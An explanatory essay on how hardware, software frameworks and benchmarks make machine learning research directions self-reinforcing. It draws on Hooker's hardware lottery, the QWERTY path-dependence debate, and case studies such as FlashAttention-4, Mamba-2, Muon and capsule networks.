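# How tools, benchmarks and hardware make research directions self-reinforcing, and what AI researchers learn from the result

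## How investment can raise the value of a research direction

A research direction is a family of methods or questions that researchers can work on for many years. It usually becomes more productive as people build software, data and machines that suit it, and without them it can look hopeless for a long time. This happened to neural networks, which now underlie nearly all leading AI systems. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation, the procedure that trains them, to 1963, and deep convolutional networks, a design suited to images, to 1982. Researchers combined the two in 1989, yet the field took some three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker attributes most of the delay to chips. The general-purpose processors of the time moved data to and from memory through a single channel, and training a network of many layers soon overloaded it. Deep networks became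 practical after researchers began running them in the 2000s on processors designed for computer graphics. Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is superior to the alternatives.

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs more accurate. The arithmetic for a whole layer is a matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. Each entry in the new table is a sum of products that doesn't depend on the other entries, so a machine with many small arithmetic units, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), can compute the entries in parallel.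 Researchers seldom program GPUs directly. They write in a framework, a software library such as PyTorch that supplies the common operations, and compare their results on a benchmark, a shared set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring.

### The loop

Investment here means everything put into a research direction that makes it more productive: researchers' time, the tuning of settings, software, data, benchmarks and suitable hardware. This investment is self-reinforcing. The first people to use a new method write their own code, collect their own data and find out by trial and error which settings work. Much of this work outlasts the project. The code becomes a library, the data become a benchmark, and the good settings end up in tutorials and become habit for graduate students. The next person to try the method can get a result for less money and test more variants on the same budget.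 More attempts then succeed, which attracts students, grants and companies, and the newcomers build more tools.

Chip makers tend to invest in a research direction late. Hooker reports that a chip pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so designers have focused almost entirely on older models with known commercial uses.

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026), a position paper that argues from historical cases, describes much the same circle outside computing, in physics and other sciences. Doctoral students spend years mastering the established methods, reviewers trained in those methods judge the papers, and grant agencies look for preliminary results, which are easiest to get with established methods.

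Economists say an option has increasing returns when each investment in it makes it more attractive to choose again. If this continues long enough, it can lead to lock-in, where any single researcher would lose more than they gained by leaving the dominant direction.

### Three claims about which direction is better

Saying that one research direction is better than another can mean at least three things, which a response curve helps to distinguish. The curve shows how a direction's results depend on the investment it has received. The claim may be that the direction gives better results today, at whatever investment each has had so far. It may be that the next unit of effort would add more there, which is a claim about the slope of the curve at its present point. Or it may be that the direction would give better results if both had received equal investment. This last claim is about intrinsic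 merit, and it compares the curves rather than present results.

The invented figures below give the percentage of test problems that methods from two research directions, A and B, solve at each level of investment. B scores higher than A at every level, so B has the greater intrinsic merit. In both directions, each further unit of investment adds less than the one before.

| Units of investment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
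|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 10 | 25 | 39 | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Direction B | 20 | 32 | 43 | 53 | 62 | 70 |

Two research directions can be compared by their present results, by how much the next unit of investment would add, or by their results at equal investment. Any one of these comparisons can disagree with the other two. Suppose B is the better direction at equal investment, but researchers have put two units into A and one into B. A solves 39% of the problems and B solves 32%, and the next unit would add 13 points to A but only 11 to B, so only the comparison at equal investment favours B. If the field goes on to four units of A and leaves B at one, A leads by 60% to 32%, but another unit would add only 2 points to A and 11 to B. Only present results then favour A. If the field had instead put one unit into A and four into B, B would lead by 62% to 25%, and only the next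 unit would favour A, where it would add 14 points against 8 in B.

The case of four units against one also shows how lock-in works. A researcher with one unit to spend who moves to B will reach 43%, while anyone can already get 60% from A. B needs three more units to overtake A, so no researcher with only one unit gains by moving first.

Real response curves are much harder to draw. Machine learning researchers call the slope scalability, which Hooker describes as the gradient of an algorithm's performance relative to the available resources. She compares two image networks, Inception V3 and Inception V4. The later version has nearly twice as many weights (41.1 million against 21.8 million), and its accuracy on a standard benchmark is 80% against 78.8%. But the number of weights is one input among many, and investment as a whole has no comparable unit. Two curves may also cross, in which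 case which direction has more merit depends on the level of investment.

Mabrok's paper has a related problem. Mabrok argues that present science is almost certainly not the best that the same collective effort could have produced, which is a claim about intrinsic merit. But the paper's formal model assigns each scientific framework a single cost, with no term for the effort already spent developing it, so the model can't be used to distinguish a poor framework from a neglected one.

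Investment can make a research direction better, so A's lead is real. Working code, clean data and fast chips help whoever uses them, regardless of why they were built. A hospital that needs a system this year should choose the one that solves 60% of its problems over the one that solves 32%, and a doctoral student with a single unit of effort may have good reason to do the same. But it would be a mistake to infer that A was the better idea all along, or that B would have done no better with the same help. Researchers can easily make this mistake because the research record contains results for each method only at the level of investment it happened to receive.

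### QWERTY and path dependence

Economists debated this pattern long before Hooker wrote about it. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard. He called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if much earlier events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome.

His example was the keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, would jam less often. The gun maker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 typewriters with the new layout, now known as QWERTY. Rival designs soon eliminated typebars. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of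 typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY.

David's explanation depends on touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and which typists learned on Remington's layout from the beginning. A machine was worth more to an employer if typists knew its keyboard, and the skill was worth more to a typist if employers owned the machine. David calls this technical interrelatedness. The cost of using a layout therefore fell as more people adopted it, which is an economy of scale. Retraining typists was expensive, which made the investment in their skill nearly irreversible. Manufacturers could change a keyboard at little expense, so they adapted their machines to the layout typists knew. David adds that expectations may have magnified a very small early lead, since buyers who think a system will win have a reason to choose it.

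The parallel with research is fairly close. A method, its software and its chips have to work together. A shared library takes less work per user as more people use it, and years of training in one method only partly carry over to the next.

David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system" and that decentralised decisions then kept it there. He also warned that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

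The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed that QWERTY was the "wrong" standard. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that it is worse than its best-known rival, the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on wartime experiments by the US Navy, which supposedly showed that retraining on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and described its faults in *Typing Errors* (1996), a combative version of their argument for the magazine Reason. The experimenters compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak with 18 who retrained on QWERTY, gave no sign of having matched the groups for ability, and measured the groups' progress differently, in a way that put QWERTY at a disadvantage. According to Earle Strong, who later tested the keyboards for the US General Services Administration,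 Dvorak himself ran the Navy experiment. In Strong's own study, ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

More recent work questions whether the QWERTY layout was an accident. On the early machine, adjacent typebars tended to jam when a typist struck their letters in succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that a Mark Twain book of some 145,000 words contains 146 successive letter pairs with adjacent typebars under QWERTY, and 2,358 under Dvorak's arrangement. QWERTY therefore suited the hardware of 1873 very well. The count does not show whether typists lost anything by keeping the layout once the jamming had stopped.

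So the keyboard is weak evidence that increasing returns lead to serious mistakes, but it is still a decent illustration of how they keep a standard in use.

### Which kind of path dependence the hardware lottery needs

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) divides path dependence into three degrees, according to whether it left anyone worse off and whether anyone could have known that at the time.

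First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects. If VHS and Beta had been equally good videotape formats, chance might have decided which one spread, and viewers would have been no worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis also include the case of a firm that keeps an inferior technology because running its old equipment costs less than buying and running new equipment. Researchers who stay with a well-equipped direction are often in the same position.

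In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know, and later evidence shows that another path would have been better. They may regret the result, but they could not have avoided it. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. People take the worse path even though someone knew of a better one, or could have found out about it, and a feasible arrangement would have led there. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market failure, and David describes a failure of this kind when he says that employers keep ignoring a ten-day payback.

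Hooker defines the hardware lottery as an idea winning for reasons other than its superiority, which requires only the first degree. But she also argues that hardware lotteries delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. That is true only if the neglected idea was the better one, so her historical thesis requires the second degree. The record of neural networks supports it reasonably well, though they eventually won after an enormous investment of their own, not in a comparison at equal effort.

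Blaming the field, or saying that funders should have stepped in, requires showing third-degree path dependence, and the evidence for that is weaker. Some people did see the problem. Hooker cites essays from the early 1980s which argued that such networks would need massive parallelism. But special-purpose machines were expensive to develop, and there was no consumer market to pay for them. Liebowitz and Margolis do not count a remedy as feasible if it costs more than it brings in. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to model how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

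Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because anyone who knows of a better option can profit by organising the switch. They illustrate this with two towns that compete for firms, using payoffs from an example by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Each firm that arrives makes a town more attractive to the next. If 100 firms will settle, a landowner in the town that is better in the long run can afford to spend up to 2,090 to attract the early ones, compared with 1,450 for a landowner in the other town, so the better town should win even if it starts behind.

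This remedy seems to work less well for research because it depends on an owner who can collect the later gains, and a research direction seldom has one. Whoever pays for the first bad years of a neglected method publishes the results, and everyone else may use them. The third degree may also require less knowledge than it first appears to. Liebowitz and Margolis apply it to a model by Robin Cowan in which users choose between technologies of unknown merit and each trial teaches something about the technology tried. A planner who valued those lessons would run trials that individual users have no reason to run. Much research looks like this. Researchers can see that spending a few units on B would be informative without knowing that B's curve lies above A's. If those units cost little and still nobody spends them, the loss is avoidable.

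## Hardware fit and the cost of testing an idea

The effort needed to test a neglected research direction depends heavily on the hardware used. A student may be able to test a method over a weekend if it suits the chips researchers already own, but otherwise the same test may take months of programming or require a chip that nobody has built. Hooker's essay is mostly about this difference in effort and how it affects the reputation of ideas.

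### Hooker's argument

The first computers were each built to run a specific program. Charles Babbage, for example, designed his difference engine only to compute polynomials. General-purpose processors separated the program from the machine. Hooker reports that microprocessors became roughly a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Few companies designed chips for a single task, because they could expect the next general-purpose processor to catch up. Machine learning researchers had no way to influence chip design, so they sensibly learned to treat it as fixed. Chip firms kept their designs secret because a leak could ruin them. Hardware, software and algorithms became separate fields, and people in each made their choices with little attention to the other two.

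Hooker combines this history with the *Anna Karenina* principle, which holds that an endeavour succeeds only if every necessary factor is present. The name comes from the novel's first line, "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." A correct algorithm will therefore fail if no machine can run it at an acceptable cost, and observers will probably blame the algorithm.

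Her earliest case is Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a machine that could in theory perform any computation. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts that were precise enough. Engineers rediscovered the stored program and conditional branching about a century later, once they had electronics. The case shows how an idea can be lost for lack of tools, but it is a weak example of a hardware lottery because no rival computer won by being better suited to the workshops of the 1830s.

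The decades between the invention of backpropagation and its acceptance fit the term better, because neural networks had a rival then. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical rules. Its programs suited LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to master. Hooker adds that most of the specialised machines that engineers got working at the time, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, also favoured logic programming. A few groups made chips for neural networks in the 1990s but soon gave up, because every redesign needed custom silicon.

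Hooker gives an example from the end of this period. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores, the working units of ordinary processors, to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Counting processors overstates the reduction in hardware, since one GPU contains far more arithmetic units than one CPU core. But four GPUs are affordable for many university laboratories, hardly any of which can assemble 16,000 cores.

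The Anna Karenina principle also limits what we can conclude from these lost decades. If one missing factor is enough to make a method fail, several may have been missing at once, and faster chips alone would not have made it succeed. Neural networks in the 1990s also lacked large collections of labelled images and convenient software. Hooker's claim that hardware caused most of the delay is about the strongest the evidence supports.

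Testing an idea is expensive if it needs a different chip. Hooker estimates that developing a next-generation chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, gives the same development time and points out that machine learning algorithms often change within weeks or months. This mismatch gives chip designers another reason to stay with established models.

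### Utilisation

Manufacturers quote a chip's peak speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A program reaches this peak only if it keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the program achieves.

Many programs run far below a chip's peak speed because its arithmetic units have to wait for data. Fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it, so a fast program has to use each number many times after fetching it. Matrix multiplication does this well. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes about two billion operations and involves three million numbers, counting the result, or about 670 operations per number. Adding the two tables also involves three million numbers but takes only one million operations, so the chip spends nearly all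 its time moving data.

Specialised units widen the gap, because modern AI chips owe most of their peak speed to circuits that only multiply matrices, and a program that needs some other operation leaves those circuits idle. Even doing less arithmetic may not help. Unstructured pruning, for example, deletes the individual weights that matter least, which leaves zeros scattered through the network's weight matrices. A standard matrix unit multiplies the zeros too, so a network that has lost half its weights can take as long to run as before. Hooker cites pruning as a successful technique that did not fit the chips of 2020, though some of the first designs to support it were already on the market.

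Suppose a chip can perform at most 1,000 trillion operations per second (1,000 teraFLOP/s). A method built from matrix multiplications runs at 50% utilisation, or 500 trillion operations per second, while an irregular method runs at 5%, or 50 trillion. The irregular method has to achieve ten times as much per operation to match the matrix method in the same time. Even if it achieves five times as much per operation, which would be a remarkable discovery, an experimenter who gives each method a day on the chip will find that it achieves only half as much as the matrix method.

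The handicap also reduces how many settings researchers can try, and new methods seldom work well at the first one. In the time it takes to run the irregular method once, a competitor can run ten experiments of the same size with the matrix method and keep the best.

Cutting computation tenfold worsens the results by much less than tenfold, however. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg cite research on language models in which doubling the computation lowered the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only about 5%. At that rate, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 16%. An irregular method that lowered it by 20% at an equal number of operations would therefore still do better with a tenth of the computation. But few new ideas start with an advantage that large, and researchers may drop a method with a real advantage of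 10% after one disappointing run.

### Chips and attention shape each other

Low utilisation can be a result of neglect, because a better program can close part of the gap to the hardware's peak speed. Better programs have made a large difference for attention, the central operation in most current language models.

Transformers are models built around attention, an operation that lets each word in a text draw on the others. The model first computes a score for every pair of words with one matrix multiplication. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax, which requires an exponential (a constant raised to the power of the score) for every pair. Finally, it uses the weights to average information from the words in a second matrix multiplication.

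Matrix units have improved faster than exponential units. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) compares NVIDIA's Hopper chips with their successor, the Blackwell B200. Matrix throughput per processor block doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 operations per clock cycle, while exponential throughput stayed at 16. For a typical piece of the calculation, 128 words compared with 128 others, the two matrix multiplications take 1,024 cycles on the B200, as do the exponentials. On Hopper the multiplications would have taken 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could finish while the multiplications were still running.

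Zadouri and colleagues designed FlashAttention-4 around this imbalance. The program computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials on the units for ordinary multiplication and addition. It splits the exponent of each power of two into a whole part and a fraction, so that 2^3.5 becomes 2^3 × 2^0.5. It handles the whole part by adjusting the number's stored exponent, and uses a cubic polynomial to approximate two raised to the fraction. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the dedicated exponential unit, but rounding to 16 bits hides nearly all of the difference. The program also skips much of the rescaling that earlier versions used to keep numbers within range, and it computes the softmax for one block of words while the matrix units work on another.

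FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 71% utilisation and runs up to 2.7 times as fast as a version of attention written in Triton, a more convenient language for programming GPUs. Both versions perform the same operation on the same chip, so the difference in speed comes from the programming. A rival to attention that had been written only in a convenient language could be at a similar disadvantage in every comparison, whatever its merit.

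NVIDIA meanwhile changed the chip. Blackwell Ultra, the next version, performs 32 exponentials per cycle in each block. NVIDIA says it made the change for attention, because the matrix units had to sit idle during softmax, between the two multiplications. The company advertises up to twice the speed in attention layers. Its benchmark for models like DeepSeek-V3 shows a gain of about 35% for a complete pass through the network at 8-bit precision. NVIDIA's programmers also worked with the FlashAttention-4 team to build the new techniques into cuDNN, its software library. According to the team's blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*, the latest cuDNN is about as fast as the team's own program.

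There is therefore documented evidence that a research direction shapes its tools and that those tools reinforce the direction. The programmers and the chip's engineers only had to believe that people would keep using attention, not that it was the best possible method.

Each adjustment moves the bottleneck, which gives someone a reason to make another. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that 4-bit matrix multiplication can be up to four times as fast as 16-bit on its own, but loses most of that advantage inside attention on a B200 because softmax is too slow. Some later fixes alter the calculation more deeply. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) describes two projects that replace the exponential with an affine transformation (a multiplication and an addition). *FLAMIA* (2026) stores the numbers for 32 consecutive words with one shared scale, a grouping chosen to match the chip's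 low-precision instructions. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) reworked softmax again in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, and their version ran 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4 in 24 of FlashAttention-4's own test cases.

Much of this effort is of little use to anyone working on an alternative to attention. FlashAttention-4 also made experiments faster, because its programming language cuts the compile time for the main part of the program from 55 seconds to 2.5. The language would work equally well for other GPU programs, but the tested code that a newcomer can copy and modify is for attention.

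Chips that run only transformers would make research on transformers much more self-reinforcing. *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, describes such a chip, Sohu, from the American start-up Etched. According to the article, Etched built the transformer's structure into the silicon and so removed the overhead that makes GPUs flexible. But Etched (2026) announced in June that its systems were also running Mamba, a model design without attention, and in August it again mentioned "non-transformer designs". Neither press release gives speeds for individual models, so Mamba may run badly on these systems. Still, a company known for betting on transformers now finds it worthwhile to advertise that its systems run other designs too.

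The same announcements indicate what a new chip costs today. Etched needed three years to deliver its first rack and had raised 1.9 billion dollars by August 2026. That sum has to cover manufacturing as well as design, but it suggests that Hooker's 30 to 80 million dollars would pay for only the first stage.

### Rewriting a rival as matrix multiplication

A method without attention can still use the matrix units if someone can express it as matrix multiplications. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg call this "MatMul-reduction", by analogy with how computer scientists convert one hard problem into another. A method that still works after the conversion immediately benefits from decades of work on compilers and chips.

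Mamba is a good example. It belongs to the recurrent models, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary called the state. In the simplest case the state after word *t* is

h_t = a · h_(t−1) + x_t

where x_t is the new input and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old inputs fade. Each step depends on the one before, which suits a parallel chip badly. But the first three states can also be written out in full:

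- h_1 = x_1
- h_2 = a·x_1 + x_2
- h_3 = a²·x_1 + a·x_2 + x_3

The coefficients form a table with the rows (1, 0, 0), (a, 1, 0) and (a², a, 1). Multiplying this table by the list of inputs gives all three states at once. A real model tracks many such quantities in parallel. If they share the same *a*, their inputs form a second table, and a single matrix multiplication computes all their states.

One table for a whole text would be too large, since its size grows with the square of the text's length. For 8,192 words, it would have about 67 million entries. Mamba-2, which Tri Dao and Albert Gu published in 2024, therefore cuts the text into chunks, uses one table for each chunk and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 128 words, the same text needs 64 tables with about a million entries in total.

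Dao and Gu gave up some generality to do this. In the first Mamba, each part of the state could fade at its own rate, but the conversion requires large groups to share one. Mamba-2 uses the time saved to support a larger state. So the version of Mamba that makes the best use of the matrix units is one that Dao and Gu had already altered to fit them.

Optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, have changed in similar ways. For each table of weights, training produces a gradient G, a table of the same shape that gives the direction in which to change each weight. A few strong patterns often dominate G. Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, evens them out by multiplying G on both sides by inverse fourth roots of matrices that it accumulates from past gradients. Computing these roots usually involves long chains of steps that each depend on the one before, which GPUs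 handle slowly.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, obtains a closely related update from matrix multiplications. Every table can be factored as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the patterns and Σ contains their strengths. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient, its update is

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

which keeps the patterns and sets every strength to one. The same result comes from scaling G down and then repeating the step X → 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which contains only multiplications and additions of matrices. Each repetition turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Muon uses a faster formula of this type and accepts strengths that are only roughly equal.

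Muon drops the matrices that Shampoo accumulates, so Muon's success does not show how the full Shampoo would have done on a chip that computed matrix roots quickly.

Several recent language models combine attention with recurrent layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H (2025) replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) keeps full attention in only one layer out of four. Their designers keep some attention because a recurrent state has a fixed size and loses details that attention can look up exactly. These models are good evidence that researchers can partly move away from a dominant design, even after enormous investment in it. They are much weaker evidence that researchers can move away from designs that suit current hardware, since their recurrent layers also run mostly as matrix multiplications. Nobody knows how many other methods were too hard to recast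 as matrix multiplications, because a method that runs too slowly to test at scale produces few results.

### Does matrix multiplication win on merit?

Perhaps luck had little to do with it. Moving data takes more time and energy than arithmetic on any ordinary electronic chip, so engineers would always have had a reason to favour an operation that performs hundreds of calculations for every number it moves. Power and silicon area are also limited, and Zadouri and colleagues note that engineers tend to devote them to the components that matter most. On this view, being suited to efficient hardware is part of what makes an idea good.

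Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) find support for this in the history of machine translation. In 2005 Franz Och of Google presented a statistical system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. Each doubling of the data improved it by about the same amount. Other researchers spent years trying to add grammar and meaning to such systems, but according to Saphra and colleagues, that work led to no lasting inventions.

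But neural networks then abruptly displaced the statistical systems, which had gained the most from scale and had seemed unbeatable for about a decade. Saphra and colleagues say that new hardware made the change possible. Which method scales best therefore depends partly on which kind of computation has become cheap. The amount of matrix multiplication available to AI researchers has grown rapidly since 2012. Researchers have had no comparable increase in other operations, so if a method would improve just as steadily with one of those, its absence from the winning methods is weak evidence against it.

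The physical argument is stronger, but it supports only a general preference for regular arithmetic that reuses its data. It does not explain why a B200 can perform 512 matrix operations for every exponential. NVIDIA chose that ratio, and it doubled the exponential throughput in the next version when it saw that attention needed it. If a different method had been dominant, NVIDIA might have chosen a different ratio.

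Hooker points to the human brain as a sign that deep networks may not be the only way forward. The brain has about 85 billion neurons, runs on about as much power as an electric shaver and learns through local adjustments instead of one global calculation. Its example shows that other efficient designs can exist in living tissue, but doesn't establish whether anyone could build one in silicon at a reasonable price.

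She points out that nobody can easily model how an idea would have fared on different hardware. That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes the winning ideas were the best ones, but it is also a problem for her own thesis, because the neglected ideas might have failed even on hardware made for them. Matrix multiplication itself seems to deserve much of its success, given the physical argument and the variety of methods that researchers have managed to convert to it. Rankings of the methods built on it are more doubtful, because programming alone can change the speed of one operation by a factor of 2.7.

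Keeping hardware general enough for outsiders would also make it less efficient. Yazdanbakhsh reports that Google's specialised TPU chip achieved 30 to 80 times more operations per watt on neural networks, so without specialised hardware the field could have run far fewer experiments of any kind. He recommends chips that combine fixed units for the most common operations with a flexible part for new ones, even if this makes them modestly less efficient. The GPU is an encouraging precedent, since its makers had made a graphics chip general enough for scientific computing.

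## Software frameworks and their fast paths for standard operations

A flexible chip is of little use to a researcher who can't program it. Several layers of software lie between a researcher and a GPU, and other people have written and tuned most of them for the operations they needed themselves. Researchers whose methods use the same operations benefit from this work without having to repeat it, but a method that needs a different operation may run many times more slowly on the same chip.

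### From a line of Python to the chip

When a researcher multiplies two tables of numbers by writing `torch.matmul(a, b)` in PyTorch, Python does almost none of the arithmetic. PyTorch checks the tables' sizes, their number format and the chip that holds them, then calls a library from the chip's manufacturer. On an NVIDIA GPU this is usually cuBLAS, which covers linear algebra, or cuDNN, which covers common neural network layers. The library contains many kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, and selects one that suits the tables. The GPU then runs the kernel on thousands of threads at once.

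In a Princeton student project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) explain how a kernel can use each number many times after fetching it. A GPU has a large, slow global memory and smaller, faster memories that groups of threads can share. To multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, a simple kernel that fetches both factors of every product from global memory would read two billion numbers. A better kernel copies a square tile of each table into fast memory and works from there. With 100-by-100 tiles, it reads only 20 million numbers from global memory. The programmer has to choose the tile size, the loop order and the arrangement of the numbers in memory. Tiles that are too small or too large slow the kernel down.

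NVIDIA released cuDNN in 2014, and Nair and Jiang report that nearly all common frameworks came to rely on it and on cuBLAS. These libraries provide a fast path for standard operations, a highly optimised route through the framework and the chip.

An operation outside these libraries can still run, because a researcher can assemble it from operations that the libraries do contain. But each of these is a separate kernel, which reads its input from global memory and writes its output back. One example is the "squash" function in capsule networks, an image recognition design that Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2017. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number, which indicates how strongly a feature such as an eye is present. A capsule outputs a list of numbers, or vector. The vector's length indicates the strength of the feature, and its direction describes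 properties such as orientation. Squash keeps the direction of a vector *x* and reduces its length |x| to less than one:

squash(x) = (|x|² / (1 + |x|²)) · (x / |x|)

Squash shrinks a vector of length 3 to length 0.9. It takes about six standard operations: square every number, add up the squares for each vector, take the square root of the sum, add one to the sum, divide the root by that total, and multiply the vector by the quotient. In the network that Nair and Jiang studied, the first squash processes 921,600 numbers at a time (100 images with 1,152 capsules each and eight numbers per capsule). Running each operation as a separate kernel would read and write about 5.6 million numbers in total. A single kernel that kept the intermediate results in fast memory would do the same arithmetic but read and write only 1.8 million.

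Merging steps in this way is called fusion. Nair and Jiang fused squash with the data rearrangement just before it, and the two steps together ran 6.7 times as fast.

### What it cost to test capsule networks

Capsule networks need other unusual operations too. Each capsule in one layer predicts the output of every capsule in the next. The network compares these predictions with the actual outputs, gives more weight to those that agree, and repeats the process. Nair and Jiang's version repeats the process three times. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton wanted capsule networks to correct two weaknesses of convolutional networks, which handle rotated objects badly and keep little information about how the parts of an object fit together.

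In a position paper, *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described their difficulties in trying to work on capsules. According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), their capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic operations and a sixteenth of the weights of the convolutional network they compared it with. Yet it was slower in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, and it ran out of memory sooner.

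Adrian Colyer's 2019 blog summary of the paper gives more of the measurements. Barham and Isard first looked for a compiler, such as PlaidML or Facebook's Tensor Comprehensions, that could produce a kernel for an operation no library contained. These compilers could handle only small fragments of code, and the resulting kernels often ran far below the chip's best speed. For an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, an hour of automatic search still produced a kernel that was eight times too slow. Tensor Comprehensions once beat a hand-tuned kernel after about 17 minutes, but a complete model may need many kernels, and researchers change their models often.

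The easiest and fastest way to implement the capsule operations in both frameworks was to build them from existing ones. This meant copying, rearranging and storing about a hundred times as much data as the calculation required.

The test with an ordinary convolution is especially useful because chips are known to run convolutions fast. The eightfold slowdown therefore indicates how much speed a standard operation loses without a hand-tuned kernel, and new operations start without one.

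Careless code can slow a new method down further, and few people find the faults in a neglected method's code because few people use it. Nair and Jiang started from the most popular PyTorch version of the capsule network and, before trying a compiler, rewrote three parts of it in ordinary PyTorch. One rewrite replaced eight small convolutions with a single large one and rearranged the output. Another removed needless rearranging of data before a softmax. Together, the three changes made training 2.2 times as fast, with no new kernels. The next two most popular versions were even slower than the one they had started from. One of those two computed a layer incorrectly, and the starting version had an error in its training objective.

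Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) observed that frameworks are optimised for ordinary convolutions, which amount to one large matrix multiplication, whereas a convolution on capsules amounts to many small ones. They wrote two faster schemes for GPUs and report a fourfold speedup on their own capsule network. *CapsAcc* (2018) presents a chip design for capsules and reports that it ran the complete network six times as fast as a GPU, and the squash step 172 times as fast. Nair and Jiang made their network classify images 3.8 times as fast by changing only the software. The two projects started from different code, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but better software might well have provided much of the speedup expected from the chip.

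None of this shows that capsules were a better idea. Hooker's essay on the hardware lottery discusses the case but leaves open whether capsules are the future of computer vision. The slow software didn't stop people from trying them either, since the 2022 survey cites work on capsules for video, text, medical images and many other uses. It did make each experiment take more time and memory, which probably mattered most for large models, where running out of memory ends the experiment. The case is therefore good evidence that the fast path makes ideas outside it harder to test, but it does little to show that the field lost something valuable.

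### How fixed kernels shape programming languages

Barham and Isard were as concerned about programming languages as about speed. They argue that accelerators are hard to program well, so compiler and library writers concentrate on a few large kernels, and a framework becomes a way to call those kernels from Python. The kernels determine which operations are available and what form their input data must take, and researchers learn to think in terms of those operations.

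The order of data in memory is a simple example. A batch of colour images has four dimensions: image, colour channel, row and column. Memory is linear, so the data has to be stored with one of these dimensions varying fastest. A hand-tuned convolution kernel accepts only a few of the possible orders. If the next operation requires a different one, the framework has to rearrange all the data first, which takes time and computes nothing. According to Colyer's summary, compilers such as XLA and TVM fixed the order for expensive operations such as convolution and added rearrangements where necessary, rather than looking for the best arrangement across a whole program.

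Barham and Isard would have liked programmers to refer to dimensions by name, such as "row" or "channel", instead of by position. Programs would be easier to read, and a compiler would be free to choose the order in memory. Nair and Jiang had to do this by hand for one capsule operation. Its table of weights had four dimensions and so 24 possible orders, and they tested every one. (Even the best was only about half as fast as the standard library.)

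But named dimensions are hard to try out as long as the underlying kernels require a fixed order. People who write kernels and compilers have little reason to support flexible orders, because no popular language uses them. Each group's choice is sensible given the other's, the pattern David described for typists and typewriter makers. As a remedy, Barham and Isard proposed languages in which researchers write the kernels themselves, with named dimensions, and compilers that choose the order in memory only at the end.

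The current style also has advantages. Adam Paszke, one of PyTorch's creators, agrees that the tools have settled into a "local optimum". In the abstract of a talk, *The Present and Future of Tools for Scientific Computing*, he describes them as extremely parallel but relatively limited languages for operating on whole arrays of numbers. But he also thinks this design is one of the main reasons programmers can so easily combine accelerators with automatic differentiation, which calculates the gradients that training needs. A more expressive language would have to keep this convenience, or few researchers would switch.

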